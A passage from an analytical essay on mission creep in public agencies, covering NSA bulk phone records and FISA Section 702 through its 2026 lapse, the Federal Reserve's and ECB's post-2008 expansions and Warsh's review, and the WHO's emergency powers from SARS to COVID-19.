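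The rules were stricter about searching the records than about collecting them. An analyst could start only from a "seed" number for which there was reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to a terrorist group, and could then follow contacts up to three steps, or hops, away. The Board worked out what this meant if each number had 75 new contacts:

- First hop: 75 numbers
- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
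- Third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

In 2012, the NSA started its searches from fewer than 300 seed phone numbers. The agency was restrained in choosing them, but a single permitted search could still expose the calling records of hundreds of thousands of people.

### Obeying rules that allow a great deal

The NSA reported its own violations to the court, including serious ones in 2009. It had been checking incoming records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. For about six months, Judge Reggie Walton made the government get the court's approval for almost every search. The NSA created the post of director of compliance that year and greatly enlarged its compliance staff. The Oversight Board later blamed the violations on the programme's scale and technical complexity, and found no evidence of bad faith.

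None of these officials had the job of asking whether the country should have the programme at all. This is the main complaint of Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had headed the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security. She calls the system "intelligence legalism", which *Beyond Intelligence Legalism* (2015) defines as rules with the status of law, limited enforcement by courts, and powerful lawyers. In *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, Schlanger counts hundreds of people who spend most of their time on compliance and oversight. But their offices enforce existing rules and do not consider whether better ones would protect people more. Schlanger argues in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) that even perfect compliance would be "too paltry a goal".

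On this view, an agency can follow the law strictly while the law comes to allow more. Once lawyers conclude that the agency may do something, few people inside have reason to argue that it should not, and court-approved rules make the practice look settled. Schlanger proposes giving people who care about civil liberties real influence over the agency's decisions, instead of keeping them in weak advisory offices.

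A reply published by Just Security, a website on national security law, questions whether the NSA followed the rules and suggests that the agency's leaders used legal arguments as a smokescreen for collecting whatever might be useful. The alert list supports this, as does the fact that the government bypassed the statute altogether from 2001 to 2006. Schlanger's account fits the later years better, because the most important expansion was the reading of "relevant", which no compliance officer could have reported as a violation once it had become the rule. The two accounts are compatible, since officials can adopt a legal argument for convenience and their successors can sincerely regard it as the law a few years later.

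Legality did make a difference. The FBI had moved from watching people to breaking up their marriages, but nothing comparable happened with the NSA's phone records. Since the programme depended on a court order, courts and Congress could also end it by changing the rule.

### What the phone records achieved

In June 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders to the press. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped prevent more than fifty terrorist plots. The Oversight Board reviewed the classified evidence on the phone records and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

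The Board recommended ending the programme. The administration could have done so by not asking the court to renew it for another 90 days, but a year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that it still had not done so. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. Congress banned the practice the following month in the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request records within two hops of an approved number.

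This successor programme was narrower but still large. In 2018 the NSA received about 434 million call records from orders covering 11 targets. That year it began deleting everything it had collected under the new law, because the companies had been sending records that it had no authority to hold. It stopped the programme in early 2019, after spending about $100 million. The Oversight Board later reported that the programme had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

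The programme's suspension is a good example of an agency voluntarily cutting back, because an agency trying to maximize its tasks or budget would have been slow to give up a programme that Congress had authorized. But the cutback was incomplete. In August 2019 the Director of National Intelligence cited the programme's cost, compliance problems and limited value as reasons for suspending it, yet still asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent. Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

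### Section 702

Section 702 of FISA, a much more important power, allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies such as email providers. The FISA court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then choose individual targets themselves. They also collect the messages that Americans send to those targets.

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, after the government suffered a setback in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the FISA court approved a broad programme for terrorism cases in January 2007, but in May it insisted on approving each target itself. The administration told Congress that this had created an "intelligence gap", and Congress passed a temporary law that August.

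Congress also widened the definition of the companies that have to help with surveillance. The definition had covered phone carriers, email and cloud services, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. After the FISA court and its appeals court ruled that one company fell outside it, the government again went to Congress. The 2024 act added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but it could still cover an office landlord with access to a tenant's router. In Senate testimony, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, complained that the new definition covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The Justice Department had promised to use the change only for the kind of company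 in the court case, so surveillance has probably expanded much less than the government's legal authority.

The same act expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade. In 2025 the court approved a separate counternarcotics certification, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies had about 89,000 targets under Section 702 in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects more of the same work, but counternarcotics is a new task that Congress assigned.

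Other parts of the programme shrank. The NSA used to collect messages that merely mentioned a target's email address or phone number. The Benton Institute's *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law* recounts how the agency stopped doing so inside the United States in 2017 after failing to follow the court's rules. Congress banned the practice in 2024.

The FBI's searches of the collected data for Americans' communications also fell steeply. They had included improper searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives these totals:

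| Year | FBI searches using Americans' details |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Stricter approval rules are the likely cause. Klein (2026), a former chairman of the Oversight Board, cited an inspector general's finding that improper searches had fallen substantially. However, the totals may be too low. *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab article that draws on reporting by WIRED, describes a secret FISA court ruling from March 2026. The court objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals or records the law requires, but it approved another year of surveillance.

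### The lapse of 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and in 2026 Congress failed to renew it in time. The law was due to expire on 20 April. Opponents in both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages, and an overnight standoff in the House produced an extension of only ten days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). A further extension ran to 12 June. Before then, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Members of both parties then defeated another temporary extension (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and Section 702 lapsed that night.

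The surveillance continued because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The one-year approval from March therefore allows collection until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress acts.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warning that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". The dispute was still unresolved in early December, according to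 *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the March ruling was still secret, months after the legal deadline for publishing it.

### The agencies' defence

Intelligence officials argue that they have a duty to prevent attacks, that people blame them for missing a threat far more than for watching too many suspects, and that all three branches of government approved what they did.

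The duty is genuine, but how well it justifies a programme depends on what the programme achieves. Section 702 does well by that measure. In 2026 the Oversight Board's staff found that it "remains highly valuable", and the government attributes more than 60 percent of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing to it. The phone records programme and the FBI's domestic investigations did badly. Officials defended the phone records programme almost as confidently as they now defend Section 702, until outsiders checked its results, so their confidence is weak evidence that a programme works.

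Blame for inaction probably explains when the expansions began better than how long they lasted. Officials often argued that bulk records would have revealed that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who had phoned a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, was in the country. The Oversight Board replied that the government already knew the Yemeni number and could have traced its calls without collecting everybody else's. The fear of missing another such call makes the decision to start collecting understandable, but it is a weaker reason for continuing for years without a single clear success.

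Approval by all three branches is a strong defence of Section 702, which Congress has debated publicly and renewed several times. COINTELPRO had no such approval. The phone-records programme had it only formally. Many of the legislators who renewed the statute did not know how it was being used, and the judges heard only the government's side. The FISA court did not write a full opinion on the meaning of "relevant" until August 2013, seven years after it first accepted the government's reading of the word.

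Overseers who knew more might not have wanted less surveillance. On 6 June 2026, a few days before Section 702 lapsed, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

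## The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank since 2008

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the European Central Bank (ECB) announce their interpretations of their mandates at press conferences, whereas a secret court's reading of the word "relevant" shaped the NSA's work for years before the public heard of it. Both banks also have short written goals, legal protection from politicians, and staff who mostly trained in economics. Yet since 2008 both have taken on work that few people had expected of them, which suggests that clear goals and professional discipline are not enough to prevent mission creep.

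### Two short mandates

Congress founded the Fed in 1913 and in 1977 wrote into law its current monetary goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Officials call the first two the dual mandate. The law defines none of the three, and the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant inflation of 2 percent a year. Under other laws, it supervises banks and runs payment systems.

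The 1977 law requires the Fed to pursue these goals by keeping the growth of money and credit in line with the economy's potential, but the Fed stopped using those quantities to guide policy decades ago. The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?* summarizes Ben Dinovelli's argument that regulating credit is the Fed's only mandate, and that its focus on inflation in general, which he dates to the 1980s, is a misreading. On that view, the Fed left its mandate long before 2008, so an estimate of how far its mission has crept depends partly on the starting year.

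The ECB's mandate comes from a treaty. The bank's primary objective is price stability, and it must also support the EU's general economic policies when it can do so without compromising price stability. The treaty forbids the bank to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them, and forbids governments to give it instructions. Congress can change the Fed's goals with an ordinary law, but changing the ECB's requires the consent of every member state, so in practice the ECB and the courts have to settle most questions about what the mandate covers.

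### Emergency lending

The Fed normally lends only to banks. Since 1932 a clause, Section 13(3), has also let it lend to other businesses in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed made 123 such loans by 1936, totaling about $1.5 million, and then none for more than seventy years. In March 2008 it lent about $29 billion against the mortgage assets of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the firm. Six months later it offered up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The law already allowed both loans, though their scale had no precedent.

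Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which took some powers and duties from the Fed and gave it others. The Fed may no longer design an emergency loan for a single firm, and it needs the Treasury secretary's approval for any emergency programme. Congress moved most of the Fed's consumer protection work to a new bureau. But it ordered the Fed to test every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and to supervise other financial firms whose failure might endanger the economy.

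During the pandemic in 2020, the Fed offered credit to large companies, medium-sized businesses, states and cities. In 2011 its chairman at the time, Ben Bernanke, had told the Senate that the Fed had no intention of getting involved in state and local finance. Congress provided as much as $454 billion to cover possible losses on the 2020 programmes. Only two borrowers used the programme for states and cities. That November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend the programmes that Congress had backed. The Fed said publicly that it would rather keep them, but it closed them and returned the unused money. Congress then barred the Treasury from backing identical ones.

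### Buying bonds

A central bank usually steers the economy through a short-term interest rate. By the end of 2008 the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero, so it tried to lower long-term rates by buying bonds. A bond that pays $4 a year forever yields 4 percent at a price of $100. If heavy buying pushes the price to $125, the yield falls to 3.2 percent, and other long-term rates tend to fall too.

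The Fed pays for the assets it buys by crediting the seller's bank with reserves, which are deposits that banks hold at the Fed. Each purchase therefore adds equally to what the Fed owns and what it owes. Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026) puts the Fed's holdings at under $1 trillion before the financial crisis and about $9 trillion at their peak.

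| Date | Fed's holdings | Approximate share of annual US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $0.9 trillion | 6% |
| 2014 | $4.5 trillion | 25% |
| 2022 | $9 trillion | 35% |
| October 2026 | $6.8 trillion | 20% |

For decades, the Fed had bought small amounts of government bonds to adjust the supply of reserves. From 2008, it used bond purchases to push down long-term rates and support the mortgage market. It kept the same goals and legal powers but reinterpreted what the powers were for.

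A change in the law helped the Fed keep the bonds. Congress had already authorized the Fed to pay interest on reserves, and in 2008 it moved the start date up to October of that year. Banks will not lend to one another for much less than the Fed pays them, so the Fed could control short-term rates even while the banking system was full of reserves. In 2019, without an order from Congress, the Fed adopted this crisis arrangement as its permanent method, under the name "ample reserves".

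Large holdings then became hard to reduce. Banks organized their business around plentiful reserves, and post-crisis rules encouraged them to hold more. In September 2019, after the Fed had shrunk its holdings for two years, cash ran short and a main overnight lending rate more than doubled in a day. The Fed started adding reserves again. An institution can grow this way even if no official wants it to be bigger, because withdrawing support from a system that has adapted to it can cause trouble.

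### Climate risk at the Fed

The Fed's climate work was small by comparison. In December 2020 it joined an international network of central banks concerned with climate change. In 2023 it had six of the largest banks estimate how climate damage and a move away from fossil fuels might affect their loans. That year it and two other regulators also issued climate guidance to large banks. The Fed relied on its general power to supervise banks and reinterpreted which risks that power covered. Chairman Jerome Powell said in 2023 that the Fed was not, and would not become, a "climate policymaker". The Fed left the network three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, and the regulators withdrew the guidance that October.

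The Fed's main additions therefore have quite different legal origins:

| Addition | Source of authority |
|---|---|
| Rescue loans, 2008 | The law already allowed them |
| Large-scale bond purchases, from 2008 | The law already allowed them; the Fed reinterpreted their purpose |
| Interest on reserves, 2008 | Congress granted the power |
| Bank stress tests and wider supervision, 2010 | Congress ordered them |
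| Ample reserves, 2019 | The law already allowed it; the Fed made it permanent |
| Corporate and municipal credit, 2020 | The law already allowed it; Congress supplied backing |
| Climate-risk supervision, from 2020 | The Fed reinterpreted an existing power |

### How price stability came to cover government bonds

The ECB had to stretch its mandate further than the Fed to justify buying government bonds, because its treaty sets stricter limits on supporting government borrowing. In July 2012 Spain was paying more than 7 percent to borrow for ten years, partly because investors feared that it would leave the euro. The ECB argued that banks base their lending rates on what their own government pays. If fear of a break-up kept Spanish rates high, a cut in the ECB's interest rate would not lower rates for Spanish firms, and the ECB could not run a single monetary policy for the whole euro area.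 By its reasoning, buying the bonds would restore the link between its interest rate and the rates firms paid, and so serve price stability.

On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", within the bank's mandate. In September the ECB announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's short-dated bonds from investors, provided the government had accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. Jens Weidmann, head of Germany's central bank, objected that this came close to financing governments. The ECB never bought a bond under the plan, because the announcement alone brought yields down. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the bond-buying plan in 2015, and Germany's Constitutional Court accepted it a year later.

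The purchases that began in March 2015 had a more conventional justification. Inflation had fallen below zero, the ECB's target was just under 2 percent, and its interest rates had little room left to fall. It bought the bonds of nearly all euro-area governments, roughly in proportion to each country's share in its capital, without asking for reforms in return. The Court of Justice upheld these purchases in 2018. In 2020 the German court ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers by failing to show that it had weighed the side effects. The ECB supplied more documents, the German parliament said it was satisfied, and the purchases continued.

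In 2022 the ECB created another tool for buying the bonds of a country under market pressure, this time without requiring a rescue programme. The ECB takes account of the EU's fiscal rules but makes the final decision on eligibility itself, whereas in 2012 it had left the conditions largely to the governments that financed the rescue.

The ECB introduced climate criteria through a strategy review in 2021. It linked climate change to its primary objective by arguing that it affects prices and the value of the ECB's own assets. The ECB also had a duty to support EU policies, which by then included a climate law. From October 2022 it favoured companies with better climate records when it replaced maturing corporate bonds, until those purchases ended. In July 2025 it decided that, from the second half of 2026, it could account for climate risk by lowering the value it assigns to some corporate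 bonds that banks pledge for loans. Soomin Shin argues, in a proposal summarized by The Regulatory Review, that American law would let the Fed adopt a similar scheme.

### The case against the Fed, and the replies

Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor during the 2008 crisis, gave the fullest version of the mission-creep charge in an April 2025 lecture, *Commanding Heights*. He had supported the first bond purchases as an emergency measure, but he objected that the Fed kept buying in calmer times, which made government borrowing cheap and encouraged Congress to spend. He argued that each intervention leaves more debt and more misplaced investment, so the next shock is worse and calls for a larger intervention. He also criticized the climate network and attempts to shape employment policy around particular groups. In his view, the Fed had taken on these issues while failing at its actual job of controlling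 inflation, which soared in 2021 and 2022. He defended independence in monetary policy but thought the Fed had weakened its claim to it by acting as a general-purpose agency.

In an essay the same year, Treasury Secretary Bessent compared the new tools to "gain-of-function" research, in which laboratories make viruses more dangerous to study them. He argued that bond purchases had enriched people who already owned houses and shares, and that the Fed had a conflict of interest because it regulated the banks it lent to. He wanted other regulators to lead bank supervision, and the Fed to buy bonds only in true emergencies and in coordination with the rest of government. He also called for an independent review of the whole institution.

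Congress was responsible for much of this growth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh's Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026) points out that the Fed's role in consumer protection "derives from Congressional legislation rather than self-directed mission creep". It also considers the climate work ordinary supervision, like checking how banks handle cybersecurity. It suggests that anyone worried about the Fed's breadth might do better to ask Congress to revisit the laws.

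That reply works well for supervision, and it weakens Bessent's argument more than Warsh's. It has little bearing on the bond purchases, because Congress never asked for a $9 trillion balance sheet. On climate, it is right about the Fed's legal power but may not fully justify the Fed's choice to use it. When the Fed left the network, it said the network's work had broadened beyond the Fed's mandate.

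The conflict of interest that Bessent alleges could be real even if Congress created it. The Regulatory Review reports that Norbert Michel and Jai Kedia of the Cato Institute argue that actions that serve the Fed's monetary goals can hurt the banks it regulates, and that its supervisors failed to prevent the bank collapses of 2023. Jamie Grischkan replies that proposals to take supervision away from the Fed overlook why it became integral to the Fed's work. She would instead give it to an independent commission within the Fed.

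Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, had already taken a position between the two camps in *Unelected Power* (2018). He thinks independence is justified when legislators can state a clear goal, the public broadly accepts it, and politicians would be tempted to abandon it for short-term gain. Low inflation is such a goal, because governments like to stimulate the economy before elections. Tucker also thinks that central bankers should not choose society's winners and losers, and that an independent body should have several missions only if they are closely connected and each has its own committee.

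Tucker is especially concerned with emergencies, when a central bank that has reached the limit of its powers may have to choose between letting the economy collapse and acting without political consent. He wants legislators to decide beforehand how far it may go and who can authorize it to go further. He also wants balance sheets kept as simple as the goal allows. By these standards, buying government bonds to raise inflation is easier to defend than lending to chosen companies. The 2020 programmes are also easier to defend than the 2008 rescues, because elected officials approved and backed them. Climate criteria would need clearer instructions from legislators than the Fed ever had. His approach is difficult to apply because legislators have to set the limits for a crisis before they know what form it will take.

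### Warsh's attempt at retrenchment

Warsh took the oath as chairman on 22 May 2026. At his first press conference, on 17 June, he said that the Fed needed "a wide lens but a narrower remit", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). He also announced five task forces, whose subjects the Federal Reserve (2026) lists as follows:

- communications: how the Fed explains its decisions
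- the balance sheet: the costs and benefits of the current system
- data: better and faster information about the economy
- productivity and jobs: the effects of new technologies, including AI
- inflation frameworks: how the Fed understands and responds to inflation

Outside economists, business leaders and former central bankers lead the groups. Four of the leaders are Harvard professors, according to Moskowitz's *Federal Reserve taps four Harvard economists to serve*. The Standard's *Feds Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* contrasts this reliance on outsiders with recent reviews, which the Fed ran mostly internally. The outsiders only advise, and the committee that sets interest rates will decide what to adopt. Warsh also excluded the 2 percent inflation target from the review until the Fed meets it again.

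None of the five groups is assigned to decide which tasks the Fed should give up, and two of them are meant to widen what it studies. The Fed could still have a narrower remit, since it can study technology to set interest rates without trying to manage technology. But the IMF's economists also began by studying subjects that affected their core work, and the IMF later gave advice on those subjects.

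Warsh hoped that most of the groups would finish by the end of 2026. The balance sheet group will probably report to the committee early in 2027, and Reuters noted in late October that little was known about its work. Outsiders have been more open about their ideas. Brookings' *The case for an Elastic Reserves system*, for example, recommends supplying reserves as banks need them instead of always keeping a large stock in place.

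The clearest changes so far concern how the Fed talks. *Fed leaves rates steady in Warsh's first meeting* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Fed cut its policy statement from 341 words to 130 in June. It also dropped its hints about future interest rates, and Warsh declined to submit a forecast of his own. In October he announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would discuss only long-term strategy, with no vote on rates, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028 (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (Gerlach, 2026) explains that this needs no new law because the Federal Reserve Act requires only four meetings a year.

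The Fed's balance sheet has grown instead. The Fed started buying short-term government debt in December 2025 to keep money markets supplied with cash. Derby's *NY Fed official plays down new FOMC language on ample reserves system* (2026) reports that its holdings had risen from $6.5 trillion to $6.7 trillion by June, although it had slowed the purchases from $40 billion a month to $10 billion. Holdings stood at around $6.8 trillion in October. The committee reaffirmed the policy of ample reserves at Warsh's first meeting and continued it in its October statement, reproduced in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

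Warsh believes that the Fed's holdings distort markets and draw the Fed into decisions that belong to elected officials. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reports that a number of current Fed officials and many economists disagree and say that the present system controls short-term rates very well and does not distort markets. Even a united committee would have to move slowly, because a much smaller balance sheet would require new ways of controlling rates and looser rules on how much cash banks must hold.

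### What drove the growth

Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau bargains with a sponsor who can refuse it money, but the Fed has no such sponsor. It funds itself with bond interest and fees, and sends the rest to the Treasury. In 2007 it sent the Treasury about $35 billion, while its operating costs were under $5 billion. It could already afford far more staff and offices than it had, so it did not need another $8 trillion of bonds to pay for them.

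The bonds also exposed the Fed to losses. Suppose it buys $1 trillion of bonds that yield 2 percent and pays for them with reserves. If it pays banks 0.25 percent on those reserves, it earns $17.5 billion a year. If it has to raise that rate to 5 percent to fight inflation, it loses $30 billion a year. The Fed lost more than $114 billion in 2023 for roughly this reason. Its workforce of a little over 20,000 grew only slightly while its holdings grew tenfold.

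Self-interest may still have affected the Fed's spending and lobbying. A body that can cover its own costs has little reason to economize, and the Justice Department investigated cost overruns in the renovation of the Fed's headquarters before dropping the case. In 2010 Fed officials also lobbied successfully to keep supervising small banks, after a Senate bill proposed giving that job to other regulators. This looks like a wish to protect existing powers, but it does not explain the bond purchases or the emergency loans.

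Crises explain the timing much better. The largest additions came in 2008, 2012 and 2020, when markets were close to breaking down and central banks could act within hours. The European Central Bank's bond purchases of 2015 responded to a slower danger, falling prices. No comparable emergency prompted the climate work, and crises do not explain why the Fed made ample reserves permanent in 2019.

Government inaction contributed to the expansion of both central banks, most of all in Europe, but it cannot be the general explanation. During the debt crisis, euro-area states could not agree to borrow jointly, and the ECB was the only institution with unlimited euros. In the United States, Republican leaders in Congress asked the Fed in September 2011 not to intervene further. In July 2012 Senator Charles Schumer, a Democrat, told Bernanke that the Fed was the "only game in town" and should get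 to work. Congress as a whole gave no instruction, and the Fed started another round of purchases that September. But in 2020 Congress passed one of the largest spending laws in its history, and the Fed's holdings still grew faster than ever.

Professional belief probably determined the form of the growth. Central bankers thought that their mandates obliged them to keep trying once interest rates reached zero, and bonds were the obvious thing to buy. They were less sure of the theory behind bond buying than of their duty to act. Bernanke joked in 2014 that it "works in practice, but it doesn't work in theory", since standard models implied that it should have little effect. On climate, economists with much the same training went in opposite directions at the Fed and the ECB, and political support explains the difference better than professional culture does.

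Belief may also have led central banks to judge their own tools too generously. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková, Kempf and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of bond purchases and found that central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards. The central banks' estimates could still be more accurate, because their researchers know the programmes well, and the career pattern does not prove that anyone skewed a result. But it does give Warsh a good reason to put outsiders in charge of his review, though some of those outsiders used to be central bankers.

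## The WHO and the CDC in health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) work to prevent rare disasters as part of their ordinary job, unlike central banks, which financial crises pushed beyond their usual work. Few public bodies have a job so close to a guardian's. Both agencies have used emergency powers that hardly anyone had thought they had. The WHO's member states later wrote much of what it had done into law, while the US Supreme Court stopped the CDC after less than a year.

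### SARS and the travel warnings of 2003

For decades the WHO's main legal instrument against epidemics, the International Health Regulations, covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO could make recommendations only after a government had reported an outbreak, and governments often stayed silent to protect their trade or reputation. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes this as a national veto in practice.

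In the 1990s the WHO's permanent staff, its Secretariat, began to follow outbreak reports from professional networks on the internet. It also proposed extending the regulations to every "public health emergency of international concern". The talks made little progress because nobody could settle in advance which unknown diseases would qualify or what the WHO might recommend against them.

An unknown pneumonia, later named SARS, appeared in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO heard of it from unofficial sources and issued a global alert in March 2003. It then publicly criticized China for withholding information, breaking its custom of not criticizing members. From April it also broke with its practice by advising travellers to avoid the worst-affected parts of mainland China, Hong Kong and Canada, which no member state had ever authorized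 it to do.

The warnings were only advice, but they affected the political and economic interests of the places they covered, as Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) point out. Governments protested in public while working to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings. Toronto's warning lasted about a week.

Scholars disagree about how far the WHO overstepped its authority. Cortell and Peterson treat SARS as a major case of staff acting beyond what their principals had allowed. Others consider the breach narrow, or think the WHO's constitution permitted the staff's actions if interpreted by its purpose. The member states did not punish the Secretariat. In May 2003, before the outbreak was over, the World Health Assembly, where all members vote, asked the Director-General to keep using unofficial reports and to alert the world when necessary.

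Fewer than 1,000 people died of SARS, and the WHO Secretariat's publications presented its response as the model for future threats. The response probably saved many lives, but SARS was easier to contain than influenza would have been, because it was not highly contagious and people spread it mainly when they were visibly ill.

### What governments wrote into law

The member states adopted new regulations in 2005, and these came into force two years later. They made four main changes:

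- The regulations now cover any threat to international health, whatever the disease.
- Governments must report such events, and the WHO may also use unofficial sources.
- The Director-General decides whether an event is an international emergency, after hearing a committee of experts whom the Director-General selects.
- During an emergency, the Director-General may issue temporary recommendations to governments.

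The recommendations are still not binding, but Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014) argue in *The WHO's new emergency powers* that the recommendations carry authority in practice because governments look to them when deciding how to respond. Benvenisti (2020) takes nearly the opposite view of 2005, arguing that the member states refused to endorse the creative approach of the SARS response or commit to cooperating, and that this left the WHO weak.

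The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two sides have different powers in mind. The WHO gained the authority to declare an emergency and recommend a response, but no means of entering a country or making a government cooperate. In 2003 it had got China to act by embarrassing it, and under the new regulations such pressure still depended on the courage of whoever was Director-General.

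The WHO Secretariat already wanted a wider mandate before SARS, and had argued for much of this for years without success. It succeeded because of the crisis.

### When emergency powers last

In a 2014 article, Hanrieder and the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen warned of an "emergency trap", in which officials who can declare emergencies face fewer obstacles to declaring the next one and more pressure to do so. Kreuder-Sonnen later developed a theory in which emergency powers can either grow or shrink. His *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019) describes international bodies "bending the limits of their competence" during crises. His *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, summarizes what happens afterward.

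Those who gain from an emergency power want to make it normal, and those who lose from it want to undo it. Kreuder-Sonnen calls the two possible outcomes a ratchet and a rollback. In his view, the winner is the side that can persuade others that the power is, or is not, proportionate to the danger. A power is more likely to last under these conditions:

- People still see the crisis as severe and lasting.
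- There are clear signs that the measures worked.
- The measures do not override widely recognized rights of individuals.

His main evidence comes from the UN Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council began to impose permanent legal duties on every state and put terrorism suspects on a sanctions blacklist without a hearing. The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both practices. The lawmaking survived, and the Council used it again in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the blacklist violated basic rights. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against European measures that carried it out, and the Council gradually accepted limits. Since the same powerful states supported both practices, their power cannot explain the different outcomes.

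The theory is easy to apply too generously, because a scholar who knows which side won may find that side's arguments more credible. Kreuder-Sonnen developed the theory with SARS and the 2009 influenza pandemic in mind, so events since 2019 are a fairer test.

### The influenza pandemic of 2009

Director-General Margaret Chan used the new power for the first time on 25 April 2009, after an outbreak of swine flu in Mexico. The WHO's description of a pandemic still mentioned "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In early May, without public discussion, the WHO removed this wording from its website, which left geographical spread as the test. On 11 June it declared a pandemic.

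Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine in a pandemic, and the WHO's declaration directly activated eleven of those contracts. The disease turned out to be mild, and much of the vaccine went unused. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee secret, supposedly to protect the members from outside influence. When it published the names in August 2010, many members turned out to have close ties to companies that had profited.

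The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, issued a highly critical report. The WHO's own review committee found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the WHO's decisions, and it thought the new wording matched what the WHO had always meant by a pandemic. But it criticized the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest. The World Health Assembly endorsed the committee's findings.

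The rollback fits Kreuder-Sonnen's theory well, since the danger seemed small in retrospect and few people could point to a benefit, but it was modest. The WHO had to be more open about its experts, but the Director-General kept the sole power to declare an emergency and to choose the recommendations that follow. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen had suggested giving those two decisions to different bodies.

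The emergency trap explains the WHO's response to the next large outbreak less well. The WHO did not declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August 2014, more than four months after the outbreak became known and after nearly 1,000 deaths. An organization eager to use its emergency powers would have declared one sooner.

### COVID-19, the Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

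The WHO's experts were divided when they first met on COVID-19 in January 2020, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. An independent panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency at the first meeting. Tedros praised the Chinese government in public, and the WHO advised against travel restrictions, which most governments imposed anyway. The WHO had far more legal authority than during the SARS outbreak in 2003 but was much more deferential, so a wider mandate did not by itself make it bolder.

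By Kreuder-Sonnen's conditions, COVID-19 should have favoured a ratchet, because the crisis was undeniably severe and long. The outcome was mixed. In 2024 the member states created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but they dropped early proposals to commit governments to following the WHO's advice. In May 2025, 124 countries voted for a Pandemic Agreement on preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines and other supplies. None voted against it and 11 abstained. The text expressly denies the Secretariat any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates.

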